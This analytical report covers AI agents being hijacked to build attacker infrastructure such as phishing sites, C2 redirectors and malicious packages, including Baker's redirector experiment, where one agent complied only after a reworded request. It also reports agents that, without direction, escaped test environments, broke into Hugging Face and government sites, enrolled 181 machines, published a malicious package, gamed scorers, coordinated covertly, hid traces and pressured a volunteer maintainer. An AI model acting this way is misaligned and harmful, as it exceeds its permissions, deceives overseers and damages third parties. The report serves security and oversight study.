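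The most valuable item was a long-lived key belonging to an automated build service. It worked from any computer, so cleaning the developer's machine did not stop the attacker from using it. Mitiga explains that, depending on the key's permissions, the attacker could issue more keys, create users, start programs in the cloud account and alter the build system. An attacker can therefore build things after an ordinary leak without further help from the agent.

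Mitiga, which sells cloud security, calls this an incident but doesn't name the victim or give a date, and its account could equally describe a staged test. Microsoft has investigated real attacks that used the same lure, malicious repositories disguised as job assessments. The timings are believable for any agent that runs commands without approval.

### What the agent could build

| What the agent builds | What it needs | What the attacker gains |
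|---|---|---|
| Phishing site | A hosting token, or a temporary account that needs no sign-up; about $10 for a convincing domain | Visitors' passwords and session cookies |
| Redirector, a relay on a reputable host | A hosting token; a free plan is often enough | A harmless-looking address that hides the attacker's own server |
| Store for stolen data | A repository token or a cloud key; often free | Somewhere to collect the data without renting a server |
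| Rented computing | A cloud key, or a paid provider and a payment token | Processing power, and network addresses that belong to a real customer |
| Mailbox | An account with an email provider, or access to the user's own mailbox | Messages from a sender people trust, and confirmation codes for other sign-ups |
| Published package | A registry token; publishing is usually free | Code that runs on the machines of people who install the package |

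Few of these require a payment, and an agent could build several of them with inherited credentials, without opening an account.

Criminals already run phishing sites and similar traps, so what they gain from them is well documented. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning* describes how criminals pushed fake installation pages for two coding agents above the real pages in search results in spring 2026. Visitors who followed the instructions ran a program that stole passwords and session cookies, which can give attackers access to a company's chat channels and shared files. The Gemini version used one domain for the page, one for the download and one to receive the stolen data. An agent could buy all three within Stripe's default monthly limit.

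A redirector forwards visitors to another server, and its operator can choose where each visitor goes. Beazley Security Labs found one that sent automated scanners and researchers to harmless sites such as Google, and ordinary people to the phishing page. An investigator who checks such a link may find nothing wrong.

An attacker can store stolen data in a victim's own account instead of renting a server. In August 2025, malware that attackers had added to the Nx development tool created a new public repository in each victim's GitHub account and published the stolen credentials there (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attackers chose this method to avoid acquiring infrastructure that investigators might trace. However, because the repositories were public, anyone else could download the data too.

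An attacker can use rented computing to mine cryptocurrency, for example. In July 2026, CloudSEK recorded an attacker who ran his own agents putting a miner on other machines. The network address can be as useful as the processing power. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that one attacker broke into a victim organisation's cloud account, set up agents there, and ran a campaign to collect credentials from inside the account, so the requests came from legitimate addresses.

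Many services email new customers a code or link to confirm a sign-up, so an agent that controls a mailbox could open more accounts by itself. The six-digit code in auth.md offers little protection if the agent can register with an address it controls, although the new account would probably have no payment method. Stripe's catalogue includes email services, but none of the incidents described here involved an agent setting up a mailbox for an attacker.

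A published package can spread the attack further than the other items can. The Shai-Hulud worm, for example, spread by republishing itself inside its victims' packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found the same behaviour in a 2026 package that posed as the Bitwarden password manager. An attacker doesn't always need to steal a publishing token first. In a later Shai-Hulud wave that Akamai examined, the attackers got in through a misconfigured build process.

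Attackers were building things with victims' accounts before provisioning agents existed. The second version of the Shai-Hulud worm, in November 2025, did much of this without an AI agent. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports 796 backdoored packages, with a combined total of more than 20 million weekly downloads, and over 14,000 repositories created under more than 500 users' accounts. The worm also connected victims' machines to GitHub's automation service so the attacker could send them commands through GitHub.

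An agent is more flexible than a worm, which can use only the services its author prepared it for. An agent can read an unfamiliar host's instructions and work out how to publish there, so the attacker wouldn't need to know which host the tennis club uses. However, agents are less predictable than fixed code. The Nx malware prompted AI tools on victims' machines to find sensitive files, and Wiz found that the search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Some victims had no such tool or had not set it up properly, and Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests it received. Agents have improved since August 2025, but an attacker would still have to rely on software set up by someone else.

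### Leaking and building compared

| | Leaking a credential | Building something |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until the credential expires or someone cancels it | Until the host or owner removes it; a domain registration usually runs for a year |
| Whose name is on the account | The victim's, whenever the attacker uses the credential | Usually the victim's, even on accounts and domains the victim has never seen |
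| Whether the host's reputation helps | Only if the attacker works from the victim's account | Yes, if the site or relay is on a host that filters trust |
| Who pays | The victim, up to the credential's own limit | The victim for paid services; nobody on a free plan |
| What remains after the first credential is revoked | Nothing, unless the attacker has already copied data or made other credentials | Sites, domains, users and keys, until someone finds and removes them |

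Leaked credentials can outlast what a hijacked agent builds. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that GitHub disabled the repositories created in the Nx attack after about eight hours, but almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after that. The share fell to about 5 per cent only when GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. GitHub could find the repositories easily because they were public and had recognisable names, but it couldn't tell from a token alone whether a thief had a copy.

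A resource that attracts less attention might last longer, but there is little evidence of how much longer. ThreatFox, a public database of malware addresses, lists an address on Cloudflare's shared domain for programs that was in use in March 2026. Its first and last sightings were a little over two days apart. It may have been active before or after those sightings, and one entry isn't enough to estimate an average. A redirector only needs to stay online for as long as the attack lasts, so two days could be enough.

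The victim's name appears in the provider's records in both cases. According to Biometric Update, Google says stolen keys shift both the cost and the attribution to the legitimate account holder. When a hijacked agent builds something, it also creates new records that the victim has no reason to check. If the agent registers a domain for a fake login page with the tennis club's default contact details, a bank that investigates the page will find the club's secretary first.

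The account may belong to someone with no connection to the stolen data. When Shai-Hulud 2.0 found no GitHub credential on a machine, it looked for one already stolen from another victim and stored the new data in that person's account. Datadog Security Labs therefore warns that one user's repositories may hold secrets from several victims.

A host's good reputation can hide what a site does. A filter that blocked Cloudflare's whole shared domain would also block a great many legitimate sites, so it has to check each address separately. In July 2026, URLhaus, another public database, listed a malware address on that domain that only two of nine blocking services had blocked, one of them Cloudflare's own. In a June scan of a different address, which nobody has shown to be malicious, ScanMalware's *Security Scan Report* (2026) listed "reputable Cloudflare Workers infrastructure" among the reasons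 to consider it safe. These are only single examples of how a site can benefit from its host's reputation. A newly bought domain has no such history and may look more suspicious.

A leaked key can cost the victim far more than a hijacked agent could spend on building in the same time under Stripe's default limits. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, left an agent's control panel exposed. An outsider found it, asked the agent for the key to its model provider and used the key for about three weeks. METR put the value of the credits used at about $600,000.

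The biggest difference with building is that revoking a credential doesn't remove what the agent has already made. If the secretary cancels a leaked token before anyone has used it, the problem is over. But if an agent has already used the token to publish a relay, cancelling it stops further uploads but leaves the relay online. She would have to find and remove the relay separately, and check for any users or keys the agent had created. Even removing a published package from the registry does not remove the copies people have installed.

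### The experiment with a redirector

Malware on a compromised computer receives instructions from the attacker's command-and-control (C2) server. A direct connection to an unknown server may attract attention, so the malware contacts a redirector, a relay on a reputable host that passes messages between the two. *A Poisoned AI Agent Wrote My C2 Redirector* (Baker, 2026), published by the security company Origin on 10 August, tested whether a victim's own coding agent would write such a relay.

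Baker assumed the attacker already had malware on a financial analyst's computer. The malware would add a request for the relay to the agent's standing instructions and wait for the analyst to start an ordinary task. For the test, Baker planted the instructions directly in a small project containing revenue figures, then asked each agent to calculate revenue and margins by region and add a table to the project's introductory file.

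Codex CLI, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the relay during this task. In an earlier trial, Baker asked only for a one-line description of a project. Codex wrote the description, then added the relay and called it required project setup.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, refused. It recognised the design as an open relay and warned that the relay would forward users' login details to whatever server the configuration named. It offered to write a safer version and pointed out that the project had no web application for the relay to belong to. Claude Code refused again when Baker tried in a real web project, but complied after Baker reworded the request.

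Baker tabulates three runs with the two agents, although the text describes more attempts. Baker concludes that the models judged the sentence describing the relay rather than the relay itself. That goes further than the evidence, because the new wording also changed what the relay was said to do with the traffic, and Claude Code had objected to that. Claude Code may have accepted a design that seemed safer. A better test would vary the description, keep the relay's function the same, and repeat each version many times.

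Writing the relay is only one step in the attack Baker describes, and Baker did not test most of the others.

| Step | What the experiment established |
|---|---|
| The attacker changes the agent's instructions | Assumed, with malware already on the machine |
| The agent writes the relay | Observed with Codex, and with Claude Code after the rewording |
| The agent gets permission to use the network | Not bypassed in the test; with its default limits, Codex would ask the user |
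| The agent has an account with a host | Assumed; the attacker would supply a token from a throwaway account |
| The relay goes online | Not tested; the deployment step only added a line to a local log |
| The malware reaches its server through the relay | Not tested |

The experiment shows that an agent can write a working part of an attacker's system while its user thinks it is doing something else. It does not establish that the agent can provision anything with the victim's access, because the hosting account would have been the attacker's. The permission request is also a serious obstacle, since an analyst who asked for a revenue table might well wonder why the agent is trying to publish a website. Baker notes that malware could loosen the agent's limits beforehand, but defenders could detect this additional change to the machine.

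An attacker with malware on the computer and their own hosting account could publish the relay from somewhere else. Using the agent disguises the attack, because both the new code and the upload appear to come from a program the analyst uses every day. Origin sells software that monitors AI agents on company computers, and Baker ends by recommending this kind of monitoring. Baker does disclose that nothing went online and that the test was not an exhaustive benchmark.

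### Directing hijacked agents from one server

Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, a demonstration published on 16 March 2026 by a security researcher known as wunderwuzzi, describes a server that hijacked agents contact regularly to collect new tasks. The operator writes these tasks in ordinary language and can decide what the agents should build after hijacking them, whereas the attacker in Baker's experiment had to decide in advance.

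The researcher hijacked three personal assistants: Kimi Claw with a document, OpenClaw with an email and NanoClaw with a web page. The email attack needed no action from the user. In one later task, an agent opened an email inbox, took a screenshot and uploaded it to the server.

A traditional command-and-control server sends exact commands, which have to suit each compromised computer. An agent can work out the commands itself, so an attacker could send one short request to many agents whose users have different accounts. If those agents could also set up services, the attacker could ask each one to publish a page with whichever host its user already has. The demonstration did not show this, nor did it show an agent opening a hosting account or buying a domain.

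The researcher's control over the agents was unreliable. Some followed only part of their instructions, and one stopped following them after a while. Another noticed the planted instruction later, while summarising its notes for the day. This is probably a bigger problem for building things than for leaking data, because a half-finished relay doesn't work, while half of a collection of stolen passwords is still useful. An attacker with many agents could rely on the ones that finish. wunderwuzzi has not released the tool publicly.

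### The search for a confirmed case

A search of published incident reports found no confirmed case in which an outsider hijacked an agent and used it to set up infrastructure through the victim's account. The search was not exhaustive, so such a case may exist.

The closest confirmed case is the attack on Cline. Adnan Khan had shown that Cline's automated issue reviewer was vulnerable to a malicious issue title. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the reviewer could not change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions. An outsider who controlled the reviewer could leave altered files in that storage for the publishing process to pick up, and so obtain the publishing credentials.

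*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack from public records using an AI investigation tool. Someone appears to have found Khan's test project while it was public, then used the same method against Cline on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published his findings. On 17 February, an outsider used a stolen token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line package that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent, on users' machines.

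The token should have stopped working by then. Cline began replacing its credentials within half an hour of Khan's publication on 9 February, but deleted the wrong token. The management page that staff checked showed no active tokens, so they believed they had finished. The unauthorised version stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a figure of about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan reports that this version contained no malicious code, and Bargury thinks it was probably a bug hunter's demonstration.

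The hijacked agent's part in this case ended once the credential was stolen, and it was the outsider who published the package in the victim's name. The case therefore supports the older concern about leaks better than the newer one about agents building things for attackers.

Other cases resemble the scenario less. In the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks, malware created the repositories and packages. In July 2025, someone got a hostile instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. But SC Media reported that it told the assistant to delete cloud resources, and the instruction's author claimed to have designed it not to work. A website owner who writes as farrosfr found malicious code running in his Cloudflare account and suspected a stolen token, but he had no evidence that an agent was involved. The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet*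 (2026) describes an agent that moved a command-and-control server to a new setup in six minutes, but the criminal was running it himself. No outsider directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

In August 2026, researchers disclosed new ways to attack coding agents that work in automated build systems. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* describes these as demonstrations, not confirmed attacks.

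The lack of a confirmed case is hard to interpret. Stripe Projects has been open to everyone only since late April 2026, so attackers have had little time to exploit it. A case could also be hard to recognise, because the provider would see a valid request from a known customer. Investigators may not be looking for one. Zenity's *Claude Moves to the Darkside* lists what a compromised coding agent could do inside an organisation, including planting back doors and leaking credentials, but doesn't mention opening accounts, buying domains or renting servers.

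Attackers may also not need a hijacked agent. They can open free accounts themselves, as Baker assumed, and Cloudflare offers temporary accounts without asking who the user is. If an attacker only needs a free page to stay online for an hour, a hijacked agent adds little besides disguise. The victim's account is more useful when a host asks for a payment method or is less suspicious of established customers.

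## Agents that took accounts and resources without being told to

In 2026, several agents obtained accounts and infrastructure without an outsider directing them. Their developers had asked them to solve a puzzle or look something up. The agents opened mailboxes, registered a publishing account, put relays online and added machines to another company's private network.

Researchers can test whether a model can get an account by giving it the task, but most of what is known about models' tendency to do so unasked comes from accidents.

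### What models can do when asked

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench. This set of tests measures whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. The model would need money and rented machines, so it would have to fill in many of the same forms as the tennis club's agent. RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, which cover four parts of the problem: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the copy on a new machine and keeping it running.

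The Institute tested five models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. With ten attempts at each task, it had a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 task families, or in 9 counting only the hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long.

AISI used imitation services for steps that would otherwise have meant deceiving a real company, such as identity checks. This tests whether a model can complete the form and produce plausible documents, but not whether a real bank's fraud team would notice they were fake.

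Success rates on self-replication tasks rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025, according to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These rates are for separate tasks, and a model would have to complete a whole chain of them to copy itself. A model with a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4), or more often if it could retry failed stages.

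### A publishing account on a real website

Anthropic learned by accident how a newer model handles real sign-up forms. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

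In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup guide for new developers. The guide told them to install a package from PyPI, the public library of Python packages, but the package did not exist. Mythos 5 worked out that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's computers would install it. Researchers at an Israeli startup had found that real companies' guides for agents also named packages that didn't exist.

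To publish on PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for a free phone service and found none. It then tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, and all failed. Finally, it found a free email provider it could use, registered the PyPI account and uploaded the package.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

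The exercise required Mythos 5 to break into something and set no limits on where it could look, but nobody told it to open accounts. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic considers that the model went too far, whether or not it believed the internet was real.

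This evidence comes from a single model's attempt. Mythos 5 could not meet the demand for a phone number and had no money to get around it, so it found an email provider with fewer requirements. A coding agent in the secretary's signed-in Stripe session would have a payment method and might get past a phone number requirement, because Stripe's catalogue includes telephone services.

In the other two incidents, models broke into real companies' systems rather than creating new accounts. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this would be consistent with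 newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. However, that total counts every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of those runs it may never have come across a real target. The chance that a model takes an account when it has the opportunity could be much higher.

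### Two relays in twenty minutes

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI describes how its agents built something similar to the redirector in Baker's experiment, but without a planted instruction. They used Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets and host small web applications.

During a training run on 13 May, an agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. It searched the web and then tried a Hugging Face user's token that was already exposed online. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face.

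At 20:49 UTC that day, agents deployed a proxy, an application that fetches web pages for whoever calls it. It was working by 20:53, and a minute later an agent used it to search Google for a file the agents had been trying to download. At 21:08, agents used the first proxy to deploy a second under a different user's account.

The agents had published two working relays with strangers' credentials in less than twenty minutes. The known use, web search, was harmless, but whoever owned those accounts was now hosting a relay and had no reason to expect it. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these relays to the July intrusion at Hugging Face.

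### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment through flaws in a service that supplied their software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material about their tasks.

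Published dates for the intrusion differ, mostly because they refer to different events. The table follows OpenAI's chronology, except for the last recorded action, which comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July | Agents take over an outside application and enter an outside storage account |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working tokens belonging to Hugging Face users |
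| 11 July | Agents extract credentials from Hugging Face's live systems, then run their own commands there |
| 13 July | Last recorded action, at 14:14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in it |

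Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 on 9 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside machine the agents were using, so the timeline includes their preparations elsewhere. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11 to 13 July.

A smaller discrepancy is over when the agents first ran commands on that outside machine. It was 04:01 on 9 July according to Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and 08:30 according to OpenAI. Both times are about two days before the agents took anything from Hugging Face's live systems.

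### What the agents acquired

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first notice to report that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account as a relay and another as a data store, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI's August report describes the relay and data store accounts in more detail and lists other things the agents took or created.

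| Resource | How the agents got it | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|
| A user's account at an unnamed storage company | A credential that someone had exposed online | Storing data, more credentials and attack files |
| A customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company | A flaw in an application that required no login | Relaying traffic and launching actions against Hugging Face |
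| Accounts of Hugging Face users | Tokens exposed in a public dataset | Getting into Hugging Face, in combination with software flaws |
| Membership of Hugging Face's private network for 181 machines | A reusable key stolen from Hugging Face | Reaching internal systems and source code |
| Administrator accounts on OpenAI's package service | Administrator rights gained through flaws in that service | Keeping control of the service |

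Agents found the storage account's credential in a public archive of pasted text at 18:14 on 9 July, uploaded their first material 45 minutes later, and kept using the account until 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the storage company beyond the use of that one account.

In July, OpenAI counted the relay among the accounts that agents had entered with exposed credentials. In August, it described a relay at Modal in an application that required no login. If these are the same relay, as seems likely, the August description is the better one because it is later and more detailed, and the relay did not depend on a stolen login. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure, so the affected party was the customer whose application the agents took over.

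Hugging Face connected its computers using private-network software from Tailscale. One of Hugging Face's keys let automated test machines join the network and could be used any number of times. According to Tailscale (2026), the agent copied this key to a series of outside sandboxes and used it to enrol the 181 machines, each with the same access as a genuine test machine. noze instead says the agent reached 181 devices that were already enrolled. Tailscale's account is more reliable on this point because the company runs the enrolment system.

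Tailscale also says the enrolments took place "over several days". According to OpenAI's chronology, agents extracted the key at 20:18 on 11 July, and Hugging Face recorded the last action less than 42 hours later. The agents therefore added an average of more than four machines an hour.

They rented no servers. noze reports that they ran their command channel entirely on public services, including text-pasting sites, Hugging Face datasets and more than a hundred throwaway addresses at a service that captures web requests. These services were free and had good reputations, so they had no need to buy anything, and the spending limits in Stripe Projects would not have affected them.

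Agents also created accounts inside OpenAI. On 26 June, they added two administrator accounts to the package service within ten minutes. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after it failed under the agents' activity, and brought a rebuilt version online the next day. By 20 July, responders had another 22 administrator accounts to remove, and 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages.

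On 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, agents running a different OpenAI model found a stored signing key and forging code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

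Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. According to OpenAI, the benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's first notice described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. In either case, they used accounts and network access to try to pass a test. Nothing in these findings suggests that they were collecting resources for later use.

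Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that the internal research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around the limits of its environment, and that its probing of those limits became more frequent during one training run. In one task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do this. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

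Many of the agents were also following instructions from one another. A single agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Like a hijacked agent, they acted on text that neither their user nor their developer had approved, although no human outsider wrote it. One agent's idea could therefore spread to hundreds of others, so the 700 attackers should not be counted as having each decided independently to attack.

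The outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the material. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers say they disclosed any important removals. Most of the detail about accounts and relays still comes from the two companies involved.

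### The Institute's 122 runs

AISI had a similar incident within days of Anthropic's review. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs of the test. In 10 of the runs, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people and organisations.

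Scientific American reports that the Institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. The runs involved seven models, but 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sent malicious files to real people. Without being asked to, they also attempted prompt injection against other agents by planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems.

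The agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. An account that outlasts the run that created it is a bigger problem than one used only once, because the next agent can use it without having to get through sign-up.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get the volunteer maintainer of a software project to accept its code, but the volunteer refused. The Institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. The technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

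AISI's rate of 8 per cent (10 of 122 runs) is not comparable with the far lower rate in Anthropic's review, because AISI's agents all had a working internet connection and a difficult security challenge, while Anthropic's total covers a much wider range of tests. The 8 per cent may itself combine different situations, since AISI's blog post describes one challenge and its technical paper describes two.

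### Ordinary questions and government websites

All of the July incidents began with a request to break into something. But when OpenAI widened its review to other training and evaluation runs, most of the cases it found involved routine research tasks, such as reading public web pages to answer a question, an OpenAI spokesperson told the news agency AFP.

In June, an agent was looking for figures on government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it couldn't get them by the normal route, it found a flaw in a Medicare statistics service and opened internal files, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. In a separate case, agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration information and survey totals. OpenAI said the agents accessed no individual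 medical records in either case.

On 1 October, the security firm Asymmetric Security published a report on agents' activity between March and September. It found that agents had created temporary email inboxes, one of which would delete itself after 48 hours, and private accounts on an outside web service, according to the Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* identifies the service as Urlquery, which scans websites for malware, and reports that the agents collected data from 55 government and institutional sites.

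The private accounts hid the agents' searches from outsiders, but Asymmetric could not establish whether that was the purpose. An agent with restricted web access might open such an account because the scanner can load a page that the agent cannot. In either case, the agents signed up for a service that nobody had asked them to use. The disposable inbox served much the same purpose as the free mailbox that Mythos 5 found.

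Some of the activity on American government sites was less serious. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. It found no use of the Commission's credentials and no access to non-public information there (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

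On the same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. It also found activity at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI told the organisations affected

By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, gli agenti AI hanno colpito anche siti del governo USA* reports that OpenAI began with cases in which agents had bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or caused other harm. According to the article, OpenAI found that some agents had logged in with credentials they had found online. Agents had also uploaded 53 images from OpenAI's users to public hosting sites. OpenAI said it had the images because the users had allowed it to train on them, and that it had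 separated them from the users' accounts.

According to Huamani and Burke, OpenAI cautioned that notifying an organisation does not mean there was a security incident. The number of notices is therefore a poor measure of how many accounts agents took or systems they entered.

The notices could also be slow. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare statistics, on 10 September about events in June. TechRadar gives both July and mid-August as the discovery date, so OpenAI knew about a flaw in the agency's service for between about four and ten weeks while the agency did not. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

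Anthropic was faster, at least once it began looking. It identified its three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations three days later. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

### How much the test conditions explain

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that their products would have behaved differently. The tests measured how well models can attack systems, so some attacks were to be expected. The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally block dangerous security work, and gave some agents far more computation than its customers can buy. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring. AISI's tests also ran with safety filters off.

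OpenAI has some evidence for its claim. It built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and harness of the commercial Codex product. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked.

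That is a large improvement if it holds up. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the incident, and tested for the kind of behaviour it already knew to look for. Even at a hundredth of the earlier rate, a few agents could still matter, since a single agent started the message board.

The objection applies less well to the research tasks. Agents given tasks such as finding a figure on skin medicines were not told to attack anything, but some still used exposed keys, opened accounts and got around access controls. These cases show that agents can behave this way without being asked to hack, although OpenAI's agents were in training or evaluation at the time, so the cases do not show what a customer's agent would do. A blocked task and a usable credential were sometimes enough, as in Lim and Neo's simulated coding sessions, where agents used a colleague's token to open a pull request.

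The tennis club's agent could easily meet both conditions. If the secretary asks it to connect a database and the free plan is too small, the task is blocked. The agent might ask her what to do, buy a larger plan through Stripe, open a second free account with a new mailbox, or use a key found in someone else's public code. Only asking her leaves the decision with her. It is unclear from the published incidents how often a coding agent would choose one of the other three, because nobody has reported a rate for commercial agents doing ordinary provisioning work.

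The tests affected real people, including the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package, the owners of the exposed Hugging Face tokens and the volunteer who had to refuse an agent's code. Hugging Face first announced its incident, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), as an attack by an autonomous agent system. It did not know which model was behind the attack and had reported it to law enforcement. It learned that the attack came from another company's test only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the storage account that its own agents had taken over.

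## What hosts, registrars and payment firms check

When an agent requests hosting or a domain, the provider usually has only its sign-up checks to rely on. Most of these checks add a little work or expense to each new account without establishing who the customer is. The extra burden hardly matters for one account but adds up for a criminal who needs hundreds. In 2026, several companies removed some of these checks so that agents could sign up.

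### What each check costs

The tennis club's secretary goes through each check once, while a criminal whose accounts keep getting shut down has to repeat the checks for every replacement. The criminal can pay to get past most of them. The costs below are rough because the prices of stolen cards and rented phone numbers vary widely.

| Check | Cost to an honest user | Cost to a criminal | When an agent signs up |
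|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | A minute | Almost nothing, since free mailboxes are plentiful | Stripe vouches for the address; a temporary Cloudflare account needs none until someone claims it |
| Phone code | A minute, and giving out a number | The price of renting a number for one message | Stripe may ask for one, but the provider need not |
| CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs | Seconds, or longer for people with poor sight | A fraction of a cent at a solving service | Disappears along with the sign-up page |
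| Card check | A few minutes | A stolen or prepaid card | Stripe's payment token replaces it; temporary accounts need no card |
| Identity document | Minutes to days, and some privacy | A forged or borrowed document, often the most expensive item here | Neither of Cloudflare's agent procedures includes one |
| Proof-of-work, a computation that makes mass sign-up expensive | A short wait | Processor time for every account | New with temporary accounts |
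| Rate limit | Usually nothing | Waiting, or finding more network addresses | Applies to temporary accounts |
| Expiry | Claiming the account within an hour | Starting again every hour | New with temporary accounts |

Phone codes and identity documents are the hardest checks for an agent to pass alone. Claude Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number during Anthropic's test, and the models in RepliBench struggled with identity checks. But a criminal can rent a number and pass the code to the agent.

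The best evidence on which checks matter comes from domain sales. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, investigated why criminals concentrate on a handful of registrars and domain endings. They compared more than 29,000 domains, half malicious and half benign, across 73 features of the companies that sold them. The features cover the terms of registration, checks made in advance and responses to abuse, according to Korczyński (2024), in *INFERMAL Project*. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) reports that low cost, automation and a lack of identity verification all significantly increased the likelihood of abuse. (ICANN, which funded the study, coordinates the domain name system.)

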